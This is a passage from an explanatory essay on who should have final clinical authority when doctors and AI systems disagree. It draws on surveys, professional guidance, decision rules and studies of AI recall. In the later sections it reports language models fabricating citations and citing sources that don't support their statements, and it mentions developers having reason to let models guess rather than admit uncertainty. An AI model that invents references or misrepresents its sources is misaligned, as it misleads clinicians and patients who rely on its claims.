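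Under this reply, hospitals must also do more than require doctors to sign off. If accountability depends on reasoning, a doctor who approves AI drafts all day is hardly more accountable than the laboratory director. Clinicians would need enough time to think about each case and enough skill to disagree with the AI. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) explains that the ACP treats deskilling as an ethical problem because the patient suffers when an automated system errs and the physician can no longer catch the mistake.

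### What patients want

Patients may want a person to be responsible for medical decisions, whether or not philosophers can show that they need one. In 2025, Koshmanova and colleagues surveyed 51 people with localised prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. While 71% agreed that AI could improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer, only 45% wanted such tools in their own care. Another 45% were uncertain and 10% refused. Among the 28 who were uncertain or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about accountability for errors, and slightly more were highly concerned about losing human connection.

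The interviews were more one-sided, with patients consistently wanting a physician to be responsible for medical decisions and AI to be a supporting tool. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. Patients were also more willing to accept a mistake from a physician than from an AI system. Koshmanova and colleagues think this was because patients saw physicians as able to explain and justify their actions, not necessarily as more accurate.

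These results come from only 51 patients at one hospital, who had an average age of 67 and a high level of trust in medical institutions. Only four said that AI had played a part in their own diagnosis. The researchers described AI to them as a tool that would support physicians and, when asking who was responsible, suggested the doctor, the developer or both, but not the hospital. Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that how they asked may partly explain why the answers centred on physicians. They also didn't ask the question at issue here, whether patients would choose an accountable doctor or a more accurate system.

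American evidence is also hard to interpret. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the ACP cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their care. But most defenders of the clinician's authority recommend this kind of hybrid care, and the respondents who objected to it may have wanted no AI at all.

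Even good evidence about what patients prefer would support letting each patient choose more than it would support a rule that a clinician must always decide. If a patient wants a doctor to decide, respect for that patient is a strong reason to provide one. For the same reason, a patient who prefers the AI system should be able to choose it.

### What doctors and their organisations want

Doctors agree more than patients do that a physician should have the final say. In the Sermo survey, 99% wanted physicians to keep final authority, none said that AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight, and 92% thought AI's greatest value lay in reducing administrative work. EMARKETER doesn't report how many physicians answered or how Sermo chose them. Such complete agreement may reflect a real consensus or leading questions.

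The Belgian interviews by Van Cauwenberge and colleagues are more useful for understanding why doctors feel this way. They asked 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital to sort statements about imaginary decision-support systems and to think aloud as they did so. Many wanted physicians to keep final responsibility. Some of their reasons were about knowledge, in that a physician should know what is going on and would follow the system's advice if it came with enough information. Other reasons concerned professional autonomy, and some were psychological, as when one physician said, "I always want to do what I want."

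The physicians almost never explicitly cited ethical principles, even patient autonomy. This is a reason not to read the 99% as a moral judgement about what patients are owed, although the study was small, its participants had little experience of such systems, and it appeared before ChatGPT. Some may have been thinking of their patients and others of their own control over their work. The epistemic reason may also be temporary, since a system that explained its outputs well enough would remove it.

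Professional bodies give more principled reasons. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework from August, lists five enduring responsibilities:

- preserving trust through human connection
- exercising clinical judgement
- leading changes in medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession

The AMA assigns physicians the job of clinical judgement, which includes balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. It says patients will continue to rely on physicians for accountability that "technology alone cannot" provide. This is close to Parsons and Rodman's view, but the AMA offers little argument for it. Its delegates have adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage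 Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* adds that clinical tools must work at the direction of the treating physician.

The framework is more flexible than that policy suggests. The AMA says it isn't trying to preserve every task that physicians perform today, and it expects them to help define which responsibilities other staff, patients or technology can safely support. This is sensible, but it gives physicians a large part in drawing the line when they have the most to lose from moving it. Professional pride also plays some part. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AMA, the ACP and four other physician groups objected that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise. That may be a fair complaint about tone, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor and AI system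 disagree.

The ACP's position is more carefully argued. In its 2026 ethics paper, it says that AI can't be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic alliance with them. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) quotes the ACP's central demand that AI should promote and not replace "physician-independent clinical judgment" based on the patient's needs and values. But the ACP doesn't rule out autonomous AI. According to epocrates, it thinks such systems should be rare, handle only simple, low-risk decisions, and always allow a clinician to step in. This exception is narrow, but it means the ACP accepts some decisions that no clinician has made.

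## The case for dividing authority by task and by type of disagreement

Most people on both sides allow some exceptions. Meehl accepted overriding a formula in cases like the broken leg, and the ACP accepted AI making some simple decisions. Authority could therefore depend on the task, or on what the clinician and the system disagree about. Some writers propose rules for handling disagreements. Others would divide the work in advance so that fewer disagreements arise, or move much of the checking from individual clinicians to hospitals and regulators.

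### A second doctor as tie-breaker

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. A doctor makes a diagnosis, and the AI system then makes its own. The doctor goes ahead if the two match, but must ask another physician if they conflict.

Kempt and Nagel start with two equally qualified doctors who disagree, which gives each a reason to doubt their own answer. The doctors can go through the evidence together until one persuades the other or they agree that they need another test, and they share responsibility for the result. Kempt and Nagel think an AI system can't take part in this, because it doesn't respond to a doctor's reasons and can't bear responsibility for a mistake. They compare it to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the first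 doctor shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

One patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* took the same view, insisting that a second opinion has to come from another doctor or scientist and that advice from AI is "just data", like a reading from a heart monitor. Clinicians in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* were less sure. Some compared asking AI about a suspicious mole to asking an expert, and others to asking a peer or a less expert colleague.

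Language models have weakened part of Kempt and Nagel's argument since 2021, though not their point about responsibility. A doctor can now tell a model why its diagnosis seems wrong, and the model may give a reason or change its answer. But Kempt and Nagel also worried that doctors might adjust a system's settings until its diagnosis matched their own, and a doctor can do much the same with a language model by rewording the question.

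The rule works only if the doctor makes a diagnosis before consulting the AI. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel admit that a doctor might consult the system first and then construct a diagnosis to match. To prevent this, they suggest either software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis or an appeal to professional ethics. The software seems safer. They also accept that the rule gives up much of AI's speed, and that where there are no doctors, getting some diagnosis matters more than having a clear line of responsibility.

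Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement between a doctor and an AI system needs justifying too. The two can reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. They argue that if a disagreement requires another physician because nobody can question the system, agreement requires one for the same reason. Another physician would then have to look at every case, and introducing AI would slow diagnosis.

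This goes a little too far. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the doctor is right in 80, the system in 90 and both in 75. Suppose that in the 5 cases where both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. They then agree in 80 cases and are right in 75 of those, or about 94%, compared with 80% for the doctor alone. If second doctors are scarce, it makes sense to use them on the other 20 cases. The 5 shared errors would still get through, so a hospital might also check a random sample of the cases where the doctor and system agree.

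A bigger problem is that the second doctor may not be good at breaking ties. That doctor would have to settle 15 of the 20 disputed cases correctly to reach 90, the score the first doctor would get by always deferring. Doctors with similar training may make similar mistakes, and the disputed cases may be the ones that doctors find hard. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared AI with anaesthetists at grading how ill patients were before surgery, and found that disagreements were concentrated in cases where the anaesthetists themselves were divided. In such cases, the result could depend on which colleague is consulted.

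Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma add two objections that concern treatment. Waiting for a second doctor could harm a patient with a clot in the lung, because treatment must begin promptly to work. The second doctor might also recommend something else, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving three opinions instead of two. The objection about delay is not very convincing in their own example, since Dr Parker's patient is stable and could be monitored while she calls a colleague. A third opinion is a more serious problem, because the rule provides no way to choose when all three disagree.

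### What the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues reject the second-opinion rule, deference and overruling as general answers, although they accept that each is sometimes right. They object that guidelines tell clinicians to overrule AI "when necessary" without explaining when that is, which leaves room for algorithm aversion. To illustrate the danger of overruling, they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that similar incidents with medical AI are poorly documented.

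They think all three approaches share four mistaken assumptions:

1. Clinicians should always resolve a disagreement with an AI system.
2. Whoever has epistemic authority should settle it.
3. Agreement between the clinician and the system is unproblematic.
4. A disagreement makes the clinician and the system opponents.

When Pozzi and colleagues suggest leaving a disagreement unresolved, they mean that clinicians needn't rush to declare one side right, even though some treatment decisions can't wait, such as whether to give an emergency patient heparin tonight. A disagreement can be a sign that the evidence is uncertain, and the doctor can respond by repeating a test, looking for more evidence, changing a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. Many doctors would probably do this anyway. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, a survey that asked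 cardiologists what they would do if AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease, the most common answer was to investigate further, and seeking advice or a second opinion was also common.

Their objection to epistemic authority relies on Keren's demanding definition of it. If PE-TER were the authority, Dr Parker would have to stop weighing its recommendation against what she can see. If Dr Parker were the authority, PE-TER's recommendation would count for nothing. This is a good objection to deference but a weaker one to leaving the decision with a clinician, because Dr Parker can make the final decision and still treat PE-TER's recommendation as evidence, as a surgeon does with a radiologist's report.

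Pozzi and colleagues worry about agreement for much the same reason as Jongsma and Sand, who are two of the three co-authors. They borrow the term "false confirmation" for cases in which a clinician and a system are both wrong and their agreement makes the clinician more confident. Interviews in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* suggest that the risk is real, because cardiologists said they would trust a system if it confirmed what they thought.

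Pozzi et al. point out that good colleagues often disagree and that doing so helps them test their ideas, so a clinician and an AI system that disagree need not be opponents. If they use different information, each may have part of the answer. The next step depends on why they disagree, and for Dr Parker's patient there are several possibilities.

Dr Parker and PE-TER may disagree because they have different evidence. PE-TER might rely mainly on the scan, while Dr Parker can see how the patient is coping. They may also have the same evidence but weigh it differently, for instance if one gives more importance to the history of bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that there is an objective baseline for acceptable risk, so they expect some disagreements of this kind to be inevitable. They may also disagree about values. Besides being cured, patients may care about understanding their illness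 or avoiding a treatment that went badly before.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might take PE-TER's recommendation into account and prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, neither deferring to PE-TER nor simply overruling it. She would also have to be open with the patient about the clot and monitor the outcome.

A compromise isn't always sensible, though. In the invented figures used earlier, the full dose prevented three clots and caused two serious bleeds in 100 patients. Suppose a short course prevented one clot and caused one bleed. Patients who thought a bleed less than one and a half times as bad as a clot would do best on the full dose, and those who thought it worse than that would do best with monitoring, so the short course would be best for nobody. Dr Parker should therefore ask how similar patients fared on the short course before choosing it, rather than assume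 that the middle option is the safe one.

### Whether this tells a clinician what to do

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for every disagreement would be undesirable because the sources of disagreement vary too much. They are probably right, but without a protocol, a doctor on a night shift has little guidance. They criticise the guidelines for not explaining when to overrule AI, but their own account is open to the same criticism. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could describe any disagreement as a difference in values and continue to practise as before. Their account also leaves the final say with Dr Parker, since she decides how much of PE-TER's advice to use, so in practice it is closer to keeping the decision with a clinician than they suggest.

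Their distinction could support a more definite division of authority than they propose:

- If the doctor and the system have different facts, the doctor should enter the missing ones, check anything she has overlooked and ask again.
- If they have the same facts but predict different results, the one with the better record on that kind of prediction should usually prevail. If nobody knows which that is, another test or a specialist's opinion may help.
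- If they agree on the likely results but rank them differently, the patient's ranking should count.

*Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, by Pozzi and Jongsma, includes a case that fits this scheme well. A 68-year-old has symptoms that could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and would send the patient home with a follow-up appointment, while the system recommends admission and cardiac tests. The disagreement is mostly about a fact that tests can help establish, and missing a heart problem is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. The doctor should therefore probably order the tests, even if she is fairly confident. In Dr Parker's case, no test can establish whether a bleed would be worse than another clot.

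Pozzi and Jongsma also ask whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 legal paper, warns that patients can't reasonably judge between a doctor and a system when they aren't equipped to assess either. That is a good reason not to ask Dr Parker's patient whose prediction is more accurate, but the patient doesn't need medical training to explain how much they dread another bleed.

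But doctors often can't tell what kind of disagreement they are having. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of evidence a system uses, the harder it is to see which of them mattered. If Dr Parker doesn't know whether PE-TER used the history of bleeding, she can't tell whether it lacked that fact or gave it little weight.

### Separate jobs for AI and clinician

Another way to handle disagreements is to arrange the work so that the clinician and the system rarely answer the same question. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and Eric Topol argued for this approach in radiology, which they call role separation, in a July 2025 editorial, *Beyond Assistance*. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its correct findings. If reading the same scan together leads to both biases, it may be better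 for the radiologist and the AI to work separately.

The editorial describes three arrangements. In the AI-first model, the system does the early work, such as gathering relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the scan and the system does later work, such as drafting the report. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes the third, case allocation, in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear the images are.

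The first two arrangements hardly affect final clinical authority, because the radiologist still interprets every scan. A system that gathers the history can still influence that interpretation by leaving something out. Case allocation gives the AI more authority. Suppose a department sends AI the 60% of chest X-rays that look most straightforward and no radiologist reads them. Kempt and Nagel want a disagreement to bring in another doctor, but no disagreement could come to light here because the AI's reading would be the only one.

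Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the department sorts its cases and how often the system fails on cases that look easy. Rajpurkar and Topol propose clinical certification of the systems, and in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies could certify them. They were waiting for general systems that could handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does. "We're not there yet," Rajpurkar said in 2025, though systems have improved a lot since then.

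### Systems that pass cases to a clinician

The AI system itself can allocate cases, most simply by using a confidence threshold. It might act alone when it estimates that its answer has at least a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise pass the case to a clinician.

This method doesn't account for how well the clinician would do. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed an alternative called learning to defer. Developers train the system on past cases that include the human expert's decisions, so it learns which cases the expert is likely to handle better than it would. Suppose the system has a 70% chance of being right about one scan and the radiologist has a 55% chance, while for another scan their chances are 95% and 99%. If accuracy is all that matters, the system should keep the first scan and pass the second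 to the radiologist. A 90% threshold would do the opposite in both cases.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a related method on past mammograms from British breast screening. Their software learned when to rely on the AI system and when to pass the case to clinicians, using the AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' readings and the true results. Compared with the usual process, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may arbitrate, it produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The result is impressive, but it came from old scans, and the radiologists never worked with the software.

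A simpler version is already in use. K Health, an AI tool for virtual urgent care, questions patients before the visit and makes a recommendation only when it is confident. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited a study of 461 visits with this tool in favour of autonomous AI. According to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the researchers began with 733 visits for common complaints, dropped 94 with incomplete records and then another 133, about a fifth of the remainder, because the tool's confidence was low. The comparison with physicians therefore doesn't cover the cases the tool would have left to them. This makes the study weaker evidence for replacing doctors, but quite good evidence for dividing cases between doctors and AI.

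A system can still give a wrong answer with high confidence, and nobody would check those cases. The division of authority also needs updating as systems and clinicians change. If radiologists stop seeing easy scans, they may get better at hard ones through practice, or they may lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like.

These methods also need a right answer to learn from, which a mammogram usually has and Dr Parker's treatment decision doesn't. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest that a system could mark a "scope boundary" when a recommendation depends on the patient's own experience and that information is missing. PE-TER could then estimate the chances of a clot and a bleed, and leave the choice of treatment to Dr Parker and her patient. However, Starke and colleagues warn that a system can be too cautious. If PE-TER marked a boundary in every case, doctors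 would soon ignore it.

### Making oversight the institution's job

All these proposals rely on clinicians to handle the cases they receive, which several recent papers argue asks too much of individuals. Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The endocrinologist is free to override the tool, but would then have to document the reasons for not doing a biopsy, reassure the patient and risk liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Accepting the tool's answer is easier but could lead to unnecessary care. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who already have too little time.

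Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues take the criticism further in *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They argue that oversight by a clinician is often symbolic, and that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that individual reviewers can't detect. Some arithmetic supports the second point. Suppose a system misses a disease in 3% of the patients from one minority who have it, but in only 1% of other patients who have it. A doctor who sees 50 patients from that minority with the disease each year should expect one or two misses a year instead of one every two years, and could easily mistake the difference for bad luck. A hospital group with 5,000 such patients should expect 150 misses instead of 50, a difference that would be hard to overlook if it kept the right records.

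Abulibdeh and colleagues would treat AI as one voice in clinical discussions, give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and move liability towards the organisations that design and deploy them. They also point out that in many poorer countries, clinicians have so many patients that constant human oversight is unrealistic. Kempt and Nagel's rule would also be hard to follow in such places, because there may be no second doctor.

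A less sweeping proposal would keep clinicians' oversight but make hospitals provide what clinicians need to carry it out. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Dr Parker has the authority to reject PE-TER's recommendation, and she can intervene by not prescribing the drug. But she doesn't know enough about its comparison group, and on a busy night she may not have time to find out. Giving her more authority wouldn't help with either problem. Even a doctor who meets all four conditions may still override the system in the wrong cases.

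In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, separates governance that can be central, such as review by a national regulator, from governance that must be local because each hospital is different. Much of the local work falls to the clinician in the room, who presumably knows the patient and the hospital and so has to make sure that the system works safely there. Clinicians are in effect the last level of governance for medical AI, and Price argues that they are poorly prepared for this role. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the current approach as placing "too much reliance" on them.

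Price's levels suggest a sensible division of work for PE-TER. A regulator could test whether it predicts clots and bleeds accurately, the hospital could check that it does so for local patients, including those with kidney disease, and Dr Parker could find out what this patient fears. The hospital could also learn from disagreements. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a design paper on connecting AI to hospital records, suggests letting clinicians record a brief reason when they disagree with a system. It warns against treating a high override rate as proof of error, because the disagreements may reveal missing context or a badly chosen threshold. If twenty doctors rejected PE-TER's advice because of bleeding, the hospital would have a stronger reason to investigate than if only one had.

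Even with institutional oversight, someone or some system still needs the final say at the bedside. A hospital committee can suspend PE-TER or restrict it to certain patients, but it can't meet at three in the morning to decide whether a particular patient gets heparin.

### Where the three positions part

Supporters of the three positions disagree about facts as well as principles. Deferring to AI is easier to justify if its wider recall leads to better decisions for real patients and if clinicians' corrections usually make those decisions worse. Keeping the decision with a clinician is justified if there is evidence that clinicians add something the system lacks, or if people are willing to accept worse results for the sake of accountability. Dividing authority works only if someone can tell in advance which cases the AI and the clinician should each handle, or can recognise during a disagreement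 that the system is wrong. A hospital also can't hand a decision to AI if regulators forbid it, and doctors might not use their own judgement freely if they alone are liable for the result.

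## How much literature and how many cases AI and clinicians can recall

The claim that AI has wider recall than clinicians combines two claims, one about published research and one about patients' records, which mostly concern different systems. The language models that doctors consult were trained on text, while the largest models of patients' records were trained on coded medical events, not papers. The comparison also depends on whether AI is measured against what a doctor remembers or what a doctor can look up.

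### The size of the literature

PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical research, held over 39 million citations in March 2025, according to Mac Sweeney (2026) in *The challenge of staying up-to-date in critical care*. *Standalone Intra-Articular Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders*, a review that searched PubMed in March 2026, gives the total as over 40 million.

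The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics* show 1,567,478 new citations in the 2023 fiscal year, or about 4,300 a day. That was fewer than in 2022, but the yearly number has risen steeply over the long term. MEDLINE, the core of PubMed, added 392,354 citations in 1995 and 1,279,327 in 2023, according to the library's *Citations Added to MEDLINE by Fiscal Year*.

PubMed has 40 million citations and adds 1.6 million a year. At that growth rate of 4%, it would take about 18 years to double, so the claim people sometimes make that medical knowledge doubles every few months can't be true of papers. *The augmented physician* (Bouabida, Chaves and Anane, 2026) repeats a version of this claim, but is more convincing when it distinguishes the volume of publications from validated knowledge. Much new research is exploratory, of uneven quality or relevant to few patients,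 while the basic approach to hypertension or diabetes stays much the same for years. A doctor who missed most of last year's papers may have missed little that would change most patients' care.

Some papers matter a great deal, though. In one trial Mac Sweeney cites, turning patients with severe lung failure face down during ventilation roughly halved deaths, but few intensive care units adopted the practice. Scepticism and practical obstacles partly explain this, but Mac Sweeney thinks that being unaware of new evidence is, in general, a significant obstacle to adopting it. Even specialists find it hard to follow the field, because MEDLINE lists 156 critical care journals (more than 20 of them irrelevant) and general medical journals also publish important trials.

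*Drug information resources used by nurse practitioners and collaborating physicians* quotes a 2004 estimate by Brian Alper and colleagues that keeping up with the journals relevant to primary care would take 627.5 hours a month, or about 29 hours every weekday. *Evaluation of the informatician perspective* cites a survey in which American internists reported reading journals for 4.4 hours a week in 2000. That is about 19 hours a month, or 3% of Alper's total. Paediatricians in a 2007 report read journals for about an hour a week.

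These figures are old, and the gap has probably widened since. But Alper's estimate assumes that somebody appraises every article, whereas sensible doctors rely on guidelines and systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Even these are now too numerous to read. According to *Trial Files*, researchers were publishing about 140 randomised trials and 80 systematic reviews a day by around 2020, and the reviews were commonly about a year behind the newest trials.

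### What happens to a doctor's knowledge over a career

Doctors also forget things, and some of what they remember goes out of date. Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai examined 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and quality of care in *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (2005). In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured. Another 13 found that they did worse on some outcomes, and only two found any improvement with experience.

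This is less damning than it looks, because many of the evaluations tested whether doctors knew or followed current guidelines, which gives an advantage to recent graduates who were taught from them. Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues compared death rates instead in *Physician Age and Outcomes in Elderly Patients in Hospital in the US* (2017). Within 30 days of admission, 10.8% of patients with doctors under 40 had died, compared with 12.1% of those with doctors aged 60 or older. But age made no clear difference among doctors who treated many patients, so regular practice may protect against much of the decline.

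### Cases in a career and cases in a model

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, for 35 years would have 154,000 encounters, but with far fewer patients, because many return.

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, pools de-identified records from the health systems that use its software in a database called Cosmos. By August 2026, Cosmos covered more than 320 million patients and 23 billion encounters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on part of Cosmos, covering 118 million patients and 8.5 billion encounters between 2012 and April 2025. About 55,000 doctors would have that many encounters in their careers. The paper calls the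 models Comet, but Epic's *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights* now uses the name Curiosity.

The models work much like language models, with medical events in place of words. Each patient's record becomes a sequence of diagnoses, test results, drugs, procedures and time intervals, and the model learns to predict what comes next. Given a new patient's history, the model generates many possible futures. If 5 out of 25 include a stroke, the estimated risk is 20%.

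The difference in scale matters most for rare conditions. Suppose a disease affects one person in 50,000, and our doctor's 154,000 encounters were with about 15,000 different people. The doctor has roughly a one in four chance of ever meeting a patient with the disease. A database of 118 million people should contain about 2,400 such patients, if somebody diagnosed and recorded the disease. A specialist who receives referrals for the disease may have seen dozens.

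Waxler and colleagues tested the models on 78 tasks, such as predicting complications of diabetes. The models generally matched or beat software trained for a single task, and the largest did best. The exception was patients being treated for high cholesterol. In this group, the largest model scored 0.93 at predicting chronic heart failure, which means that 93% of the time it gave a higher risk to a patient who would be diagnosed within a year than to one who wouldn't, but a model trained only for that task did better. The researchers don't explain why. They compared the models only with other software, so their results don't show that the models predict better than doctors.

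The records are numerous, but each contains little detail. The training data contained 115 billion events, or about 14 per encounter, while a doctor who remembers a patient usually remembers much more than 14 codes' worth of information.

Patient records show how patients did on the treatments their doctors chose, and doctors don't choose at random. If they give full-dose anticoagulants mainly to patients who seem robust, those patients will tend to do well partly because they were already robust. More records of the same kind would make the estimate of the treatment's effect more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. Statistical adjustment helps only if the records include whatever made the doctors think those patients were robust.

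This problem is directly relevant to PE-TER's recommendation of the full dose. The nearest real equivalent of PE-TER may be Epic's Best Care Choices for My Patient, which shows clinicians how similar patients responded to different treatments. Fierce Healthcare reports that nearly 60 organisations have it. A related feature, which finds "look-alike" patients, was used by clinicians only 25,000 times in a year, far less often than they consult OpenEvidence. Twenty organisations are validating Curiosity, which Epic plans to release in March 2027.

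### How a language model recalls a fact

Each time a language model predicts a word during training, the training software adjusts the model's settings slightly to make the correct word more likely. This happens trillions of times. Each passage leaves only a very large number of small adjustments, which overlap with those from every other passage, and no record of its source.

The largest Comet model has 1 billion parameters and learned from 115 billion events, so it cannot store them all. Language models sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, but mostly when it appeared many times in the training text.

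Repetition also helps models recall facts. Thousands of documents mention that heparin can cause bleeding, so training reinforces that fact far more than a side effect that appears in a single case report. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured this effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) by counting how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. As the count rose from about 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of one large model, BLOOM, rose from 25% to over 55%.

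Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect language models to make errors on rare facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of them wrong after its initial training on that text. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer, so developers who want high scores have a reason to let their models guess.

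AI models recall well-documented medical facts very well from training. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested several models on dermatology questions. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, answered 92.7% of 2,207 multiple-choice questions correctly without looking anything up. This score may slightly overstate its recall, because the questions were public and could have been in its training text. The researchers also left out questions for which their search software found too little evidence, and those may have been the more obscure ones.

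Rare diseases are harder for language models. Justin Reese and colleagues gave language models 5,213 published cases of rare genetic disease in a 2025 paper, *Systematic Benchmarking Demonstrates Large Language Models Have Not Reached the Diagnostic Accuracy of Traditional Rare-Disease Decision Support Tools*. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, an older program that compares a patient's features with a curated database, did so in 35.5%. The database has the same kind of entry for a disease found in three families as for one found in thousands, but a model trained on text has seen much less about the rarer disease. Today's models are much stronger than o1-preview, so the result may well have changed.

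### References that don't exist

Citations are especially hard for a model to recall. An ordinary paper's authors, title, journal and year may appear together only a few times in the training text, while the citation format appears millions of times. A model can therefore give a correct finding and attach a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist.

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models* (2025), Jake Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write literature reviews on three disorders. It invented about a fifth of its 176 citations. The rate was 6% for major depression but nearly 30% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, about which researchers have written much less. GPT-4o is now well behind the leading models and rates have probably fallen,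 but one would expect a gap between familiar and obscure subjects because of the way models are trained.

Fabricated references have started to appear in the published literature. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of 97.1 million references in nearly 2.5 million papers. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

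Language models are the suspected cause, since the rise coincides with their spread. Fake references are still rare, at about one in 24,000 over the whole period, but they are increasing quickly. They affect both doctors and AI systems, because both may trust a claim based on its references. Topaz said that other papers were already citing some of the fakes.

### What retrieval adds

CORA, built by Chanda and colleagues, is a typical recent retrieval system. It searches a database of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then checks whether the passages it found are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it rewrites the search and tries again, up to three times. It then writes an answer with links to the passages.

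Retrieval helps most where recall from training is weakest. With CORA, GPT-5 gained 3.4 percentage points on cases published after its training, but only 0.3 on the older public questions. Retrieval also helped weaker models more than stronger ones. However, CORA found sufficient evidence for only 45.5% of the older questions. A system can't retrieve what isn't in its database, so the other 54.5% were left to recall from training.

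Looking things up also makes a big difference in diagnosing rare diseases. Weike Zhao and colleagues built DeepRare, which combines a language model with searches of medical databases and the literature (*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, 2025). Given descriptions of patients' symptoms, it ranked the right disease first about 57% of the time. The next best method, a language model that reasons before answering, did so about 33% of the time.

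Retrieval makes invented references less likely because the software links to documents it has found, but those documents may not support the answer. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o answered medical questions using web search, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements.

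Doctors can search the literature too, so comparing a model that can search with a doctor who can't would be unfair. In two studies cited by *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, a literature search system raised clinicians' share of correct answers from 29% to 50% and from 32% to 46%. They still got at least half the questions wrong, which suggests that finding papers is only part of the difficulty.

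Time also limits what doctors can look up. The same article cites three American studies in which doctors left between 45% and 70% of their clinical questions unanswered. *Is it worth publishing Open Access?* cites a review that puts the figure as high as 77% and attributes it to a lack of time and access. A system that can search and summarise in seconds may help mainly by answering questions that doctors would otherwise drop.

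### Outdated and retracted findings

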